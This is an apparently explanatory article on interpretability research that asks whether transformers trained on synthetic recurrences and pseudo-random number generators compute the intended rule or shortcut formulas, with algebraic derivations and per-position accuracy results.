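# Does a transformer read the positions that determine the answer? Intended and shortcut solutions in synthetic sequence tasks

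## The positions that determine an answer and the other ways to predict it

A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes sequences, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Most transformers learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, called the target, from the items before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. In its example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The items can also be numbers. Researchers who want to know how a transformer reaches its predictions often train a small one on sequences generated by a short formula, where every target has exactly one right value.

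A network can predict such targets correctly by applying the formula to the few past values it depends on. It can also rely on some other regularity, such as repetition in the sequences, without ever computing the formula. Which method it uses affects its predictions only on sequences where the two methods give different answers. Finding out which one a trained network uses is harder than it sounds, partly because of how transformers move information around, and partly because "the positions that determine the answer" can mean two things.

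### How an attention head gathers information

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as an architecture in which a single mechanism, attention, carries information from one position of the sequence to another. At heart it is a weighted sum, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, explain. Each position has a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the item there. An attention head, the unit that performs the sum, multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To gather information for position $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of each position $j$ that it may use:

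$$s_{ij} = \frac{\text{query}_i \cdot \text{key}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The output at position $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A model that predicts from left to right must not use later items, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

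Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the head at the fourth position computes the scores 0, 0, 3 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 1, 20.1 and 20.1, which sum to 42.2, so the weights are about 0.02, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.48. If the value vector of each position is its digit, the output is about 0.52, close to half the sum of the last two digits. This is sparse attention, concentrated on a few positions. Four equal scores would instead give diffuse attention, with a weight of 0.25 on each position and an output of 0.75, the fraction of digits that are 1s.

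The digits alone do not distinguish the last two positions from the others, so the vectors must also encode position. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves of different frequencies to the input vectors. With these waves, the encoding of a position a fixed number of steps away is a linear function of the current position's encoding. They chose the waves because they expected this property to make attending by distance easy to learn.

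Each head computes only one average per position, so the original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices. One head could then draw on the previous item while another drew on a much earlier one. After each attention step, a small feedforward network processes every position separately. In the example above, it would turn 0.52 into the prediction 1. The original design also stacked six such layers. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so a large weight on position 3 does not necessarily mean that item 3 itself matters.

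### Tasks with a known rule

Except in a few clear cases, nobody can list the earlier words that determine the next one in ordinary text. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the plural verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". But no explicit rule produced the whole sentence, so there is nothing to check a network's computation against.

In a synthetic task, a rule written by a researcher determines the answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, give this explicit rule as a reason for studying recurrences, sequences in which a formula computes each number from a few of the numbers before it (theirs mostly use arithmetic modulo 127). Researchers can also adjust the difficulty and test rival prediction strategies directly. Most importantly, they know the determining positions, which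 are the past positions the rule uses to compute the target. We can name each of these by its lag, the number of steps back from the target.

### One sequence, two computations

Take the rule that each digit is the sum of the two before it, modulo 2:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} \pmod 2$$

The result is 0 when the two digits are equal and 1 when they differ. Starting from 1, 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. The determining positions are lags 1 and 2. But the sequence also repeats every three steps, and this has nothing to do with the choice of starting digits. Applying the rule once more, to $q_{t-1}$, gives

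$$q_t = (q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}) + q_{t-2} = 2q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} = q_{t-3} \pmod 2$$

because twice anything is 0 modulo 2. A network can therefore produce the target by adding the last two values or by copying the value three steps back. From the fourth item on (the third has nothing three steps before it) the two methods agree on every valid sequence, meaning every sequence that obeys the rule throughout. More data of the same kind will not separate an adder from a copier. Chen and colleagues make the point in general: past values in a valid sequence depend on one another, so accuracy on valid sequences cannot reveal which of them a model uses.

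A sequence that breaks the rule can distinguish the adder from the copier. The rule requires a 1 after 1, 0. If the network receives 1, 0, 0 instead, the adder outputs 0 + 0 = 0, while the copier repeats the first digit and outputs 1. There are only eight sequences of three binary digits to check.

| Last three values | Obeys the rule? | Adding the last two | Copying from three back |
|---|---|---|---|
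| 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The methods agree on all the valid triples and on none of the others. Neither output in the last four rows is strictly a mistake, since a sequence that has already broken the rule has no correct continuation. Because the methods disagree on those rows, the network's outputs there can help show which method it uses.

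### Determining positions and sufficient sets

A set of past positions is sufficient if their values determine the target in every valid sequence. Lags 1 and 2 together are sufficient, and so is lag 3 alone. Because the sequence has period 3, six sufficient sets among the last six positions contain no unnecessary positions: {3}, {6}, {1, 2}, {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {4, 5}, where each number is a lag.

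Which positions determine the answer depends on whether "determine" refers to the generating rule or to the statistics of valid sequences. The rule uses only lags 1 and 2. In valid sequences, however, lag 3 alone is enough to predict the target, while lag 1 without lag 2 leaves the target at even odds, given that all four starting pairs are equally likely.

The same ambiguity appears in the logic of explaining classifiers. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as a function that is undefined on inputs that cannot occur. A sufficient reason for a decision is then a minimal set of input values that guarantees the decision on every input that can occur. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "A and not B" reduces to "A". In the triple 1, 1, 0, the target is 1. If all eight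 triples could occur, the adder's output would have one sufficient reason, that the last two values are 1 and 0, and the copier's would also have one, that the oldest value is 1. When the invalid triples are excluded, both reasons are sufficient for both functions. Gorji and Rubin intend this result, because they require functions that agree on all possible inputs to have the same reasons, whatever they do elsewhere. That requirement is sensible for finding what information suffices for a decision, but it means that sufficient reasons cannot show which of the two computations a network performs.

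Feature attribution, which divides a prediction among its inputs, has a similar split. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, distinguishes an interventional question from a conditional one. The interventional question is how the prediction changes when we set an input to a different value. The conditional question is what prediction to expect after only observing the input, given how the inputs vary together in the data. When inputs correlate, the two answers can differ greatly.

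Shapley values, a common attribution method, average an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. In the mod-2 case, with the digits 1, 1, 0, the expected prediction is 0.5 before any digit is revealed and 1 after all three are, so the Shapley values sum to 0.5. The conditional version assigns 1/3 to lag 3 and 1/12 each to lags 1 and 2, for both the adder and the copier. The interventional version assigns 1/4 each to lags 1 and 2 and nothing to lag 3 for the adder, but assigns the entire 1/2 to lag 3 for the copier.

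According to the taxonomy, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that it evaluates a model on inputs that never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. An attribution meant to show what a trained network reads has to be true to the model, which means running the network on odd inputs like 1, 0, 0. The objection still has some force, because a network may behave strangely on inputs unlike any it met in training.

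Looking at the model doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for minimal subsets of the input that lead a model to the same decision when everything else is missing. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that one prediction can have several such subsets and that many methods return only one. Some subsets are artefacts of removing the other inputs. In a text that contains the word "amazing" twice, either occurrence may seem to suffice, even though the model doesn't use the second to make its prediction.

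### Routes that reach further back

Copying from three steps back is one case of using a repeating cycle. Once a sequence has completed a full period, each target equals the value one period earlier, so the network can predict it without arithmetic. Chen and colleagues prove that every recurrence of their type repeats in this way, provided the rule gives the oldest value it reads a nonzero coefficient. The period can be very long, however, and the network can't use a cycle longer than its training sequences.

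A model can also predict the answer with an equivalent formula at longer lags, which does similar arithmetic on older values. For example, the mod-2 sequence also obeys $q_t = q_{t-2} + q_{t-4}$. This formula uses as many values as the original, but some equivalent formulas use fewer. Chen and colleagues give the example of the rule that adds the last three values. Its sequences also satisfy $q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$, which uses only two.

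A model can also predict an answer by counting over the whole sequence. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study automata, simple machines that update an internal state with each input. In the parity automaton, the state is one bit, which the input 1 flips and the input 0 leaves alone. Starting from state 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 lead to the states 1, 1, 0, 1. Each state can be computed from the previous state and the current input, but it also equals the number of 1s so far, modulo 2. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can compute the state by counting, using diffuse attention to add up the inputs and the feedforward network to take the remainder.

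Whether the count uses more positions than necessary depends on whether the sequence includes the earlier states. If it does, two positions are enough. If it contains only the inputs, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, every input so far affects the answer, so any correct solution must use all of them somehow.

The number of positions a network attends to therefore doesn't reliably show whether it follows the rule. A shortcut based on counting reads many positions, but other shortcuts read fewer than the intended solution does. Copying reads one position where the mod-2 rule reads two, and Chen and colleagues' alternative formula reads two where the original reads three.

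### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Researchers use the word "shortcut" for all of these alternatives, but in different senses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it for a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data and fails on data that differ. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Tests on similar pictures cannot distinguish these rules, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is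 "in the eye of the beholder". A synthetic sequence task is less ambiguous because its rule is written down. The intended solution is the computation that reads the determining positions and applies the rule to them.

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that reproduces an automaton's states exactly over $T$ inputs with a depth that grows more slowly than $T$, so the word doesn't imply failure. Following the automaton step by step would take $T$ updates, and so $T$ layers in a transformer. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of $T$. They also point out that if a network has learned the parity count only for the totals common in its training data, it will go wrong on rare totals, and its computational shortcut is then a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense as well.

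Chen and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly, as a formula that uses fewer past values than the rule does. A definition broad enough to cover all these cases is any computation other than the intended one that gives the right target on sequences like those in training. The mod-2 copy is a shortcut under both definitions. Liu and colleagues' definition does not distinguish it from the rule, because adding two values already in the sequence takes no more depth as the sequence grows. It is less clear whether the copy is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because it gives the right answer on valid sequences of any length, and it fails on 1, 0, 0 only if we have already decided that the adder's output of 0 is correct.

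## Why several formulas fit the same sequences

In the mod-2 example, copying from three steps back works because the sequence repeats every three steps. Rules that use larger numbers and terms from further back seldom produce sequences that repeat so quickly, but combining such a rule with shifted copies of itself gives other formulas that fit the same sequence.

An order-$k$ linear recurrence modulo a prime $p$ computes each value from the $k$ values before it:

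$$q_t = a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2} + \dots + a_k q_{t-k} \pmod p$$

The coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, with $a_k$ not zero, and the first $k$ values can be chosen freely. Chen and colleagues define a shortcut as a second formula of this kind that every sequence generated by the rule also obeys, but with fewer than $k$ active lags (lags with a nonzero coefficient). If the shortcut's furthest active lag is $k'$, it requires $k'$ earlier values to make a prediction, while the rule requires only $k$. The difference, $k' - k$, is the shortcut's delay.

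### Subtracting the rule from itself

Take the rule that adds the last three values, and write it down for two successive steps:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}$$
$$q_{t-1} = q_{t-2} + q_{t-3} + q_{t-4}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes $q_{t-2}$ and $q_{t-3}$. What remains is $q_t - q_{t-1} = q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$, or

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$$

Starting from 1, 2, 3, the rule produces the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20, 37. The shortcut gives 2·6 − 1 = 11, then 2·11 − 2 = 20, then 2·20 − 3 = 37. It cannot produce the 6, which would require a value from before the start of the sequence, so its delay is 1. The derivation works for any modulus. Modulo 2, the term $2q_{t-1}$ is zero, so the shortcut just copies the value from four steps back.

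Every sequence that follows the rule also follows the shortcut, but some sequences follow the shortcut and break the rule. After 1, 2, 3 the rule requires 6. If the next value is 7 instead, which is 1 too high, the rule then gives 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 and the shortcut gives 2·7 − 1 = 13, again 1 too high. If the sequence continues by the shortcut, every later value is also 1 higher than the sum of the three values before it.

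The subtraction also assumes that the same rule produced both values. In some of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a tag before each item shows which of several rules applies, and the rule can change at every step. Shortcuts derived from a single rule generally fail on those sequences.

### Multiples of one polynomial

Polynomials make it easier to keep track of such combinations. Let a power of $x$ stand for a number of steps forward, so that $q_t$ becomes 1, $q_{t+1}$ becomes $x$ and $q_{t+2}$ becomes $x^2$. The rule that adds three values, written as $q_{t+3} - q_{t+2} - q_{t+1} - q_t = 0$, becomes its characteristic polynomial, $x^3 - x^2 - x - 1$. Multiplying this by $x$ moves the whole equation one step later, and adding polynomials adds the equations. Both operations turn true equations into true equations, so every multiple of the characteristic polynomial describes a formula that the sequences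 obey. The subtraction above is multiplication by $x - 1$:

$$(x-1)(x^3 - x^2 - x - 1) = x^4 - 2x^3 + 1$$

*Period sets of linear recurrences over finite fields and related commutative rings* (Bush and Quijada, 2018) states the theorem that the recurrences a periodic sequence satisfies correspond exactly to the multiples of one polynomial, its minimal polynomial. For the sequence that starts with $k-1$ zeros and a 1, the minimal polynomial is the rule's characteristic polynomial. Every linear formula that holds for all of the rule's sequences must therefore be a multiple of this polynomial. A shortcut is a multiple in which most of the terms have cancelled.

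The cancellation can be less obvious than in the first example. Chen and colleagues give the rule with coefficients (2, 6, 9):

$$q_t = 2q_{t-1} + 6q_{t-2} + 9q_{t-3} \pmod{127}$$

Its sequences also satisfy $q_t = 16q_{t-2} + 81q_{t-6}$, a shortcut with delay 3. The characteristic polynomial is $x^3 - 2x^2 - 6x - 9$, and multiplying it by $x^3 + 2x^2 - 6x + 9$ gives a difference of two squares:

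$$(x^3 - 6x)^2 - (2x^2 + 9)^2 = x^6 - 16x^4 - 81$$

Both squares contain the term $36x^2$, which cancels. The sequence that starts 1, 1, 1 continues 17, 49, 82. The rule gives the next value as 2·82 + 6·49 + 9·17 = 611, which is 103 modulo 127. The shortcut gives 16·49 + 81·1 = 865, which is also 103 modulo 127. Of the three positions that determine the answer, the shortcut uses only lag 2, so it doesn't use the latest value.

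Most multiples of a rule's polynomial don't reduce the number of active lags. For example, the rule that adds the last two values has the polynomial $x^2 - x - 1$. Multiplying this by $x + 1$ gives $x^3 - 2x - 1$, which corresponds to the formula $q_t = 2q_{t-2} + q_{t-3}$. This formula has two active lags, like the rule, so it isn't a shortcut by Chen and colleagues' definition. It is still useful when the latest value is missing, as in some of their tasks.

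### How far back the shortcuts lie

Chen and colleagues use a counting argument to show that shortcuts exist for rules of any order. For order 3 it can go as follows. Dividing $x^n$ by the characteristic polynomial leaves a remainder $ux^2 + vx + w$. If two powers, $x^n$ and $x^m$, have proportional pairs $(u, v)$, then subtracting a suitable multiple of one from the other leaves only a constant:

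$$x^n - \alpha x^m = \beta, \quad\text{so}\quad q_t = \alpha q_{t-(n-m)} + \beta q_{t-n}$$

If we count proportional pairs as the same, there are only 128 different pairs modulo 127, apart from (0, 0), which gives a formula with a single active lag. Two of the first 129 powers must therefore match, so there is always a shortcut that reads at most 129 steps back.

It usually reaches back much less. If the pairs behaved like random draws, the chance of a match would pass one half at about the fourteenth power, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. The delays that Chen and colleagues state for order-3 rules lie between 1 and 13, so the furthest lag is between 4 and 16.

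With numbers this small, a computer can list all the nearby shortcuts before training. The search gets hard for large polynomials, so nobody can be sure of having found every shortcut for a sufficiently large rule. *Computing sparse multiples of polynomials* (Giesbrecht, Roche and Tilak, 2010) shows that finding multiples with few terms over a finite field is at least as hard as a problem that mathematicians consider about as difficult as factoring integers. Cryptanalysts use such multiples to attack ciphers that generate their key bits with a linear recurrence.

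### Why the sequences repeat

A single earlier value is always enough to determine the next one if the network can look back far enough, because the sequences repeat. Bush and Quijada prove that they repeat by considering the last $k$ values, which they call the state. Each state determines the next, and there are only $p^k$ possible states, so any $p^k + 1$ successive states must include some state twice. After the second occurrence, the sequence repeats the values that followed the first.

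The sequence could still open with a stretch that never repeats. For example, if we treat $q_t = q_{t-1}$ as an order-2 rule with $a_2 = 0$, the start 5, 2 leads to 5, 2, 2, 2, and the 5 never recurs. This cannot happen when $a_k$ is nonzero, because $a_k$ then has an inverse modulo $p$. We can therefore solve the rule for its oldest value, so every state has exactly one predecessor. If an opening stretch led into the loop, the first state on the loop would have two predecessors, one in the stretch and one on the loop. The sequence therefore repeats from its first item.

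The all-zero state leads only to itself, so no period exceeds $p^k - 1$. Modulo 127, this limit is 16,128 for order 2 and 2,048,382 for order 3. Some rules of each order reach the limit, as Bush and Quijada show, but others have much shorter periods. For the rule that adds the last two values, they report that the period divides $2(p+1)$ whenever the prime $p$ ends in 3 or 7, so it is at most 256 for $p = 127$.

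The same algebra also gives a formula at half the distance, $q_t = -q_{t-(p+1)}$. Modulo 7, for instance, the sequence begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 6 and continues 0, 6, 6, 5, 4, 2, 6, 1, where each value in the second group is the negative of the one eight steps earlier. Modulo 127, the lag is 128. The formula then has one active lag instead of the rule's two, but a delay of 126.

### When the network does not know the coefficients

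If every sequence in a task follows the same rule, a network can store the coefficients in its weights. In other tasks the coefficients vary from sequence to sequence, and the network has to use the earlier values to work out how to continue. The values that the rule uses are then not enough to predict the next value.

Chen and colleagues prove that $2k$ consecutive values of a sequence that follows an order-$k$ linear recurrence are enough to determine the next value. Suppose two sequences follow different order-$k$ rules but agree on $2k$ consecutive values. Both sequences, and therefore their difference, obey the order-$2k$ recurrence whose characteristic polynomial is the product of the two rules' characteristic polynomials. The difference starts with $2k$ zeros, so it stays zero and the sequences keep agreeing. The network may never be able to identify the rule (a sequence of zeros fits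 all of them), but every order-$k$ rule that fits gives the same next value.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, study a similar problem with linear congruential generators, a fast and simple way for computers to produce numbers that look random:

$$x_{t+1} = ax_t + c \pmod m$$

The rule uses only one past value, but $a$ and $c$ differ between sequences and the network is given neither. When $m$ is a power of two and at least 4, the sequence visits all $m$ values before repeating if and only if $c$ is odd and $a - 1$ is divisible by 4. Tao and colleagues test their models only on such full-period sequences.

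Three consecutive values are enough to fix the next one here. To derive this, let $d_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$, which equals $(a-1)x_t + c$. The first term is even and $c$ is odd, so every difference is odd, and odd numbers have inverses modulo a power of two. Subtracting successive steps of the rule removes $c$ and leaves $d_{t+1} = a d_t$. Dividing one difference by the one before it therefore recovers $a$, and the next value follows:

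$$x_{t+3} = x_{t+2} + a\,d_{t+1} = x_{t+2} + d_{t+1}^2\, d_t^{-1} \pmod m$$

With $m = 16$, $a = 5$ and $c = 3$, the sequence starting from 1 begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. The first two differences are 7 and 3. The inverse of 7 modulo 16 is 7, because 49 = 3·16 + 1, so $a$ = 3·7 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. The next value is then 11 + 5·3 = 26, which is 10 modulo 16 and matches the sequence.

To do this, the network needs to know the modulus. If $m$ were 17, the values 1, 8, 11 would be followed by 5 instead of 10. Tao and colleagues also train models on sequences with varying moduli, where three values are generally not enough to determine the next one.

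### Bits that repeat early

When we write the numbers in binary, the same sequences show a regularity over longer distances that requires no division. The table gives the full cycle of the example, with bit 1 as the lowest bit.

| | First eight items | Next eight items | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 | 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 | 16 steps |
| Bit 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 2 steps |
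| Bit 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 4 steps |
| Bit 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 8 steps |
| Bit 4 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 16 steps |

In general, the $w$-th lowest bit repeats every $2^w$ steps. Tao and colleagues prove this by taking each number modulo $2^w$, which keeps only its lowest $w$ bits. Because $2^w$ divides $m$, these smaller numbers follow the same rule with the same $a$ and $c$ but modulus $2^w$. The conditions for a full period still hold, so the smaller sequence has period $2^w$. Similar cycles exist for other moduli. For example, if 3 divides $m$, the remainder on division by 3 repeats every three steps in a full-period sequence.

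A network can therefore copy the lowest $k$ bits from the item $2^k$ steps back, whatever $a$ and $c$ are. It can also get bit $k+1$ by flipping that bit of the same item, because $2^k$ steps is half of the bit's cycle and the proof implies that the bit always has the opposite value half a cycle later. In the table, each of the last eight values differs by 8 from the value eight steps earlier, because the lower three bits are the same and the top bit has flipped.

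Taking every $r$-th item of a sequence also makes the higher bits easier to predict. Tao and colleagues point out that these items form another congruential generator, with multiplier $a^r$. In the example, taking every fourth item makes the multiplier 5⁴ = 625, which is 1 modulo 16, so the rule becomes adding 4 each time, which gives 1, 5, 9, 13.

The three-value formula works from the fourth item on but requires a modular division. The bit method needs little arithmetic, but it gives only part of the number unless the history is long.

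Designers of random number generators regard the short cycles of the low bits as a weakness. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studies permuted congruential generators, which run the same recurrence in a hidden state and then shift, combine and rotate its bits before output. Because the top bits of the state control the last step, every output bit has the full period $m$.

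### What exists and what training finds

All these formulas fit the sequences whether or not any network uses them. Similarly, a proof that a transformer can represent a solution doesn't show that a trained transformer will use it. Chen and colleagues specify weights for a slightly simplified two-layer transformer that handles any fixed pool of rules. After seeing $2k$ values, it predicts the rest of the sequence without a label for the active rule. For four order-2 rules modulo 127, this construction needs vectors of only 16 numbers. They also trained four larger models on four such rules at once, using vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers and up to 12 layers. All four models learned the training data but stayed near chance on new sequences.

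Algebra gives the candidate formulas and the earliest position at which each could work. Experiments are needed to find out which of them a trained network uses. The first few predictions are a good place to look first, because a network that relies only on a shortcut should fail there, before the shortcut becomes available.

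## Accuracy at each position in the sequence

Computing accuracy separately at each position in the sequence can show which solution a network uses. Suppose the rule adds the last three values modulo 127. A network that has learned only the shortcut $q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-4}$ has to guess the fourth item, because there is no value four places before it, and a guess is right less than 1% of the time. This test is the easiest to run, because it requires no new inputs and no access to the network's internals.

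Averaging accuracy over all positions hides the failure. In a sequence of 16 items, an order-3 rule leaves 13 items to predict, so a network that always misses the first of these and gets the rest right scores 92%. The network may have learned a different formula and applied it perfectly, but its score looks like that of a network that learned the rule and makes occasional errors.

### Shortcuts that become available sooner or later

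Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in two-layer transformers with a width of 1,024 (the length of the vector at each position). They trained each network on 300,000 sequences from one order-3 rule modulo 127 and tested it on 256 other sequences. The delay of the earliest shortcut ranged from 1 to 13 across the rules.

With delays of 1 and 3, the networks learned the shortcut easily but had trouble learning the rule, so their first predictions were less accurate than the rest. With delays of 5 and 7, accuracy improved first at the later positions, and the early ones caught up with more training, which suggests that the networks learned the shortcut before the rule. With delays of 9 and 13, the networks appeared to learn the rule directly, with no separate shortcut phase.

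The table shows these outcomes alongside the average score of a network that uses only the shortcut and guesses until the shortcut becomes available. The scores are for 16-item sequences, a length that Chen and colleagues use for some of their order-2 models.

| Delay | First item the shortcut can predict | Average accuracy with the shortcut alone | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th | 92% | mainly the shortcut |
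| 3 | 7th | 77% | mainly the shortcut |
| 5 | 9th | 62% | shortcut first, rule later |
| 7 | 11th | 47% | shortcut first, rule later |
| 9 | 13th | 31% | rule directly |
| 13 | 17th | 1% | rule directly |

At this length, a shortcut with delay 13 would never become available, so a network could only learn the rule or fail. The result for delay 9 is more informative, because the shortcut could still predict the last four items.

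It is also less certain. Chen and colleagues count delay 9 as large in their main text, among the cases without a shortcut phase. But they call it intermediate in an appendix, and their tests with altered inputs indicate that a network trained on a rule with this delay switches to the shortcut at later positions. They show only one or two rules per delay, so the boundaries between the outcomes are approximate and might shift with other differences between the rules, such as their coefficients.

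### Keeping test transitions out of training

Accuracy on test sequences shows that a network has learned a formula only if the network could not have memorised the answers. Memorising recurrences is easier than it seems. For example, under the rule that adds the last two values modulo 7, the 48 possible pairs other than 0, 0 form three closed loops of 16 pairs each. Sequences cut from the same loop overlap, so if a researcher divided them randomly between training and testing, most test sequences would contain steps that also occur in training. A network could predict those steps by recalling which value followed each pair.

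For order-2 rules, Chen and colleagues therefore assign whole loops, or orbits, to either training or testing. They aim to put 70% of the pairs in training and split at most one orbit to do so. They cut that orbit into two unbroken stretches so that training and test steps do not alternate along it. Modulo 127, the rule that adds two values has 63 orbits of 256 pairs, and nearly all can stay whole. A rule with the longest possible period has a single orbit of 16,128 pairs, which must be split. Its test part is one long stretch of steps that do not appear in training, except where the two parts join.

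The order-3 experiments lack this protection because Chen and colleagues drew those sequences at random. There are 2,048,383 possible triples modulo 127, and 300,000 sequences of 16 items contain 3.9 million steps from a triple to the next value. At that length, about 85% of the steps in a test sequence would also occur in training, so a network could reach at most about 85% accuracy by memorising. Memorising would not explain the failures at the first predictions, because a memorised table of triples works equally well at every position.

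### High averages without the rule

A high average can also be misleading when a network learns two order-3 rules at once and the input does not indicate which rule a sequence follows. When at least one rule had a shortcut with delay 1, Chen and colleagues' networks reached about 95% accuracy overall but failed at the first prediction. The researchers attribute this failure to the shortcut not being available yet. When both rules had longer delays, no network generalised, even at a width of 4,096.

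With unlabelled rules, though, the first prediction is difficult for another reason. Any three values can start a sequence under either rule, so even a network that had learned both rules could not determine which one produces the fourth item. In their general setup, Chen and colleagues score such tasks from the fifth item on, when the fourth can be used to check which rule applies. By then, all the values needed for a shortcut with delay 1 are available, but a network that had learned only shortcuts would need one more value to determine which shortcut fits. The failure is still a sign that the networks don't use the original rules, but it may occur because they cannot identify the active rule rather than because an old value is missing.

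On order-4 rules, Chen and colleagues saw networks generalise only where they learned a shortcut with two active lags, such as $q_t = 2q_{t-1} - q_{t-5}$ for the rule that adds the last four values. The longest lag in each of the four shortcuts they list is five steps, so each has a delay of 1. On the rule with coefficients (1, 2, 3, 6), a six-layer network and a two-layer network of width 4,096 both fitted the training sequences but did not generalise. On two further rules, networks of width 4,096 failed to fit even the training data.

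Most order-4 rules have no such shortcut nearby. The counting argument that gave about 14 powers of $x$ for order 3 gives about 150 for order 4, where a match has to occur among 16,257 kinds of triples. Success on an order-4 task in these experiments therefore depended on an unusual property of the rule and is not evidence that the network can combine four values.

### A ladder of accuracy on congruential generators

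A shortcut for a recurrence solves the whole task as soon as it becomes available. But in the output of linear congruential generators, different bits repeat at different distances, so the accuracy of a network that exploits the repetition should improve in stages.

Tao and colleagues found that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can learn to predict these sequences when the modulus stays fixed. Their main example uses a model with a width of 768 and a modulus of 2,048, so every number has 11 bits. They trained the model on 100,000 sequences with varying multipliers $a$ and increments $c$, and tested it on values of $a$ and $c$ absent from training. The model received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication of its binary digits.

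The network's accuracy jumps at each position $2^k$, and the curves for different multipliers and increments coincide exactly. When Tao and colleagues converted the predictions to binary, they found that the network gets more bits right as it sees more of the sequence, again with sharp changes at positions $2^k$. The overall accuracy equals the product of the accuracies for the 11 bits. For example, a network that gets the lowest seven bits right and guesses the other four would predict the whole number correctly one time in 16. With one more bit right, it would be correct one time in eight.

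These are the positions where copying becomes possible, because the lowest $k$ bits repeat every $2^k$ steps. The attention weights fit this account. To predict the number at position $t$, the head attends most strongly to position $t - 2^k$, for the largest $k$ the sequence allows, and second most strongly to $t - 2^{k-1}$. At position 200, for instance, it attends mainly to the positions 128 and 64 steps back. It also gives small weights to several other distances that are multiples of smaller powers of two.

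Tao and colleagues then tested what each part of this pattern contributes. When they let the head attend only to the item with the largest weight at each position, the network could still copy the lowest $k$ bits but not the higher ones. Letting through the two items with the largest weights improved copying, but accuracy on the higher bits remained poor. The many small weights therefore matter for the higher bits.

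How the network calculates those bits is less clear, but it probably does not use the following formula. In the 16-number example from the previous section, each value equals twice the value two steps back minus the value four steps back. For example, 2·11 − 1 = 21, which is 5 modulo 16. The same formula holds modulo 2,048 for full-period sequences with lags of 32 and 64, or of 64 and 128. From about the 65th item on, the two items that the head attends to most would therefore be enough to calculate every bit. But the network fails on the higher bits when it has only those two, which is evidence against the formula unless blocking the other items disrupted the calculation itself.

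The network's vectors for the numbers are arranged in a way that suits copying bits. The direction in which they vary most separates odd numbers from even ones, and the next two directions group them by their remainder modulo 4. Numbers that share more low bits have more similar vectors. After the attention step, individual units in the feedforward network respond to regularly spaced target values, each with its own spacing, and their combined output identifies one number.

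Tao and colleagues obtained similar results for digits in base 2 and base 3 with a modulus of 7,776, which is $2^5 \cdot 3^5$, so the method is not specific to binary.

### Whether copying bits is a shortcut

A network that used the three-value formula would be right from the fourth item on. This network still makes errors early in that range, so it does not use the formula. These early errors are strong evidence because the preceding items already contain enough information to compute the answer.

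Li and Zeng (2025) show theoretically in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* that a transformer with one layer and one head can also generate such a sequence by multiplying the latest value by $a$, adding $c$ and taking the remainder. Their construction has $a$ and $c$ built into its weights, whereas the network of Tao and colleagues has to handle values of $a$ and $c$ that were not in its training data.

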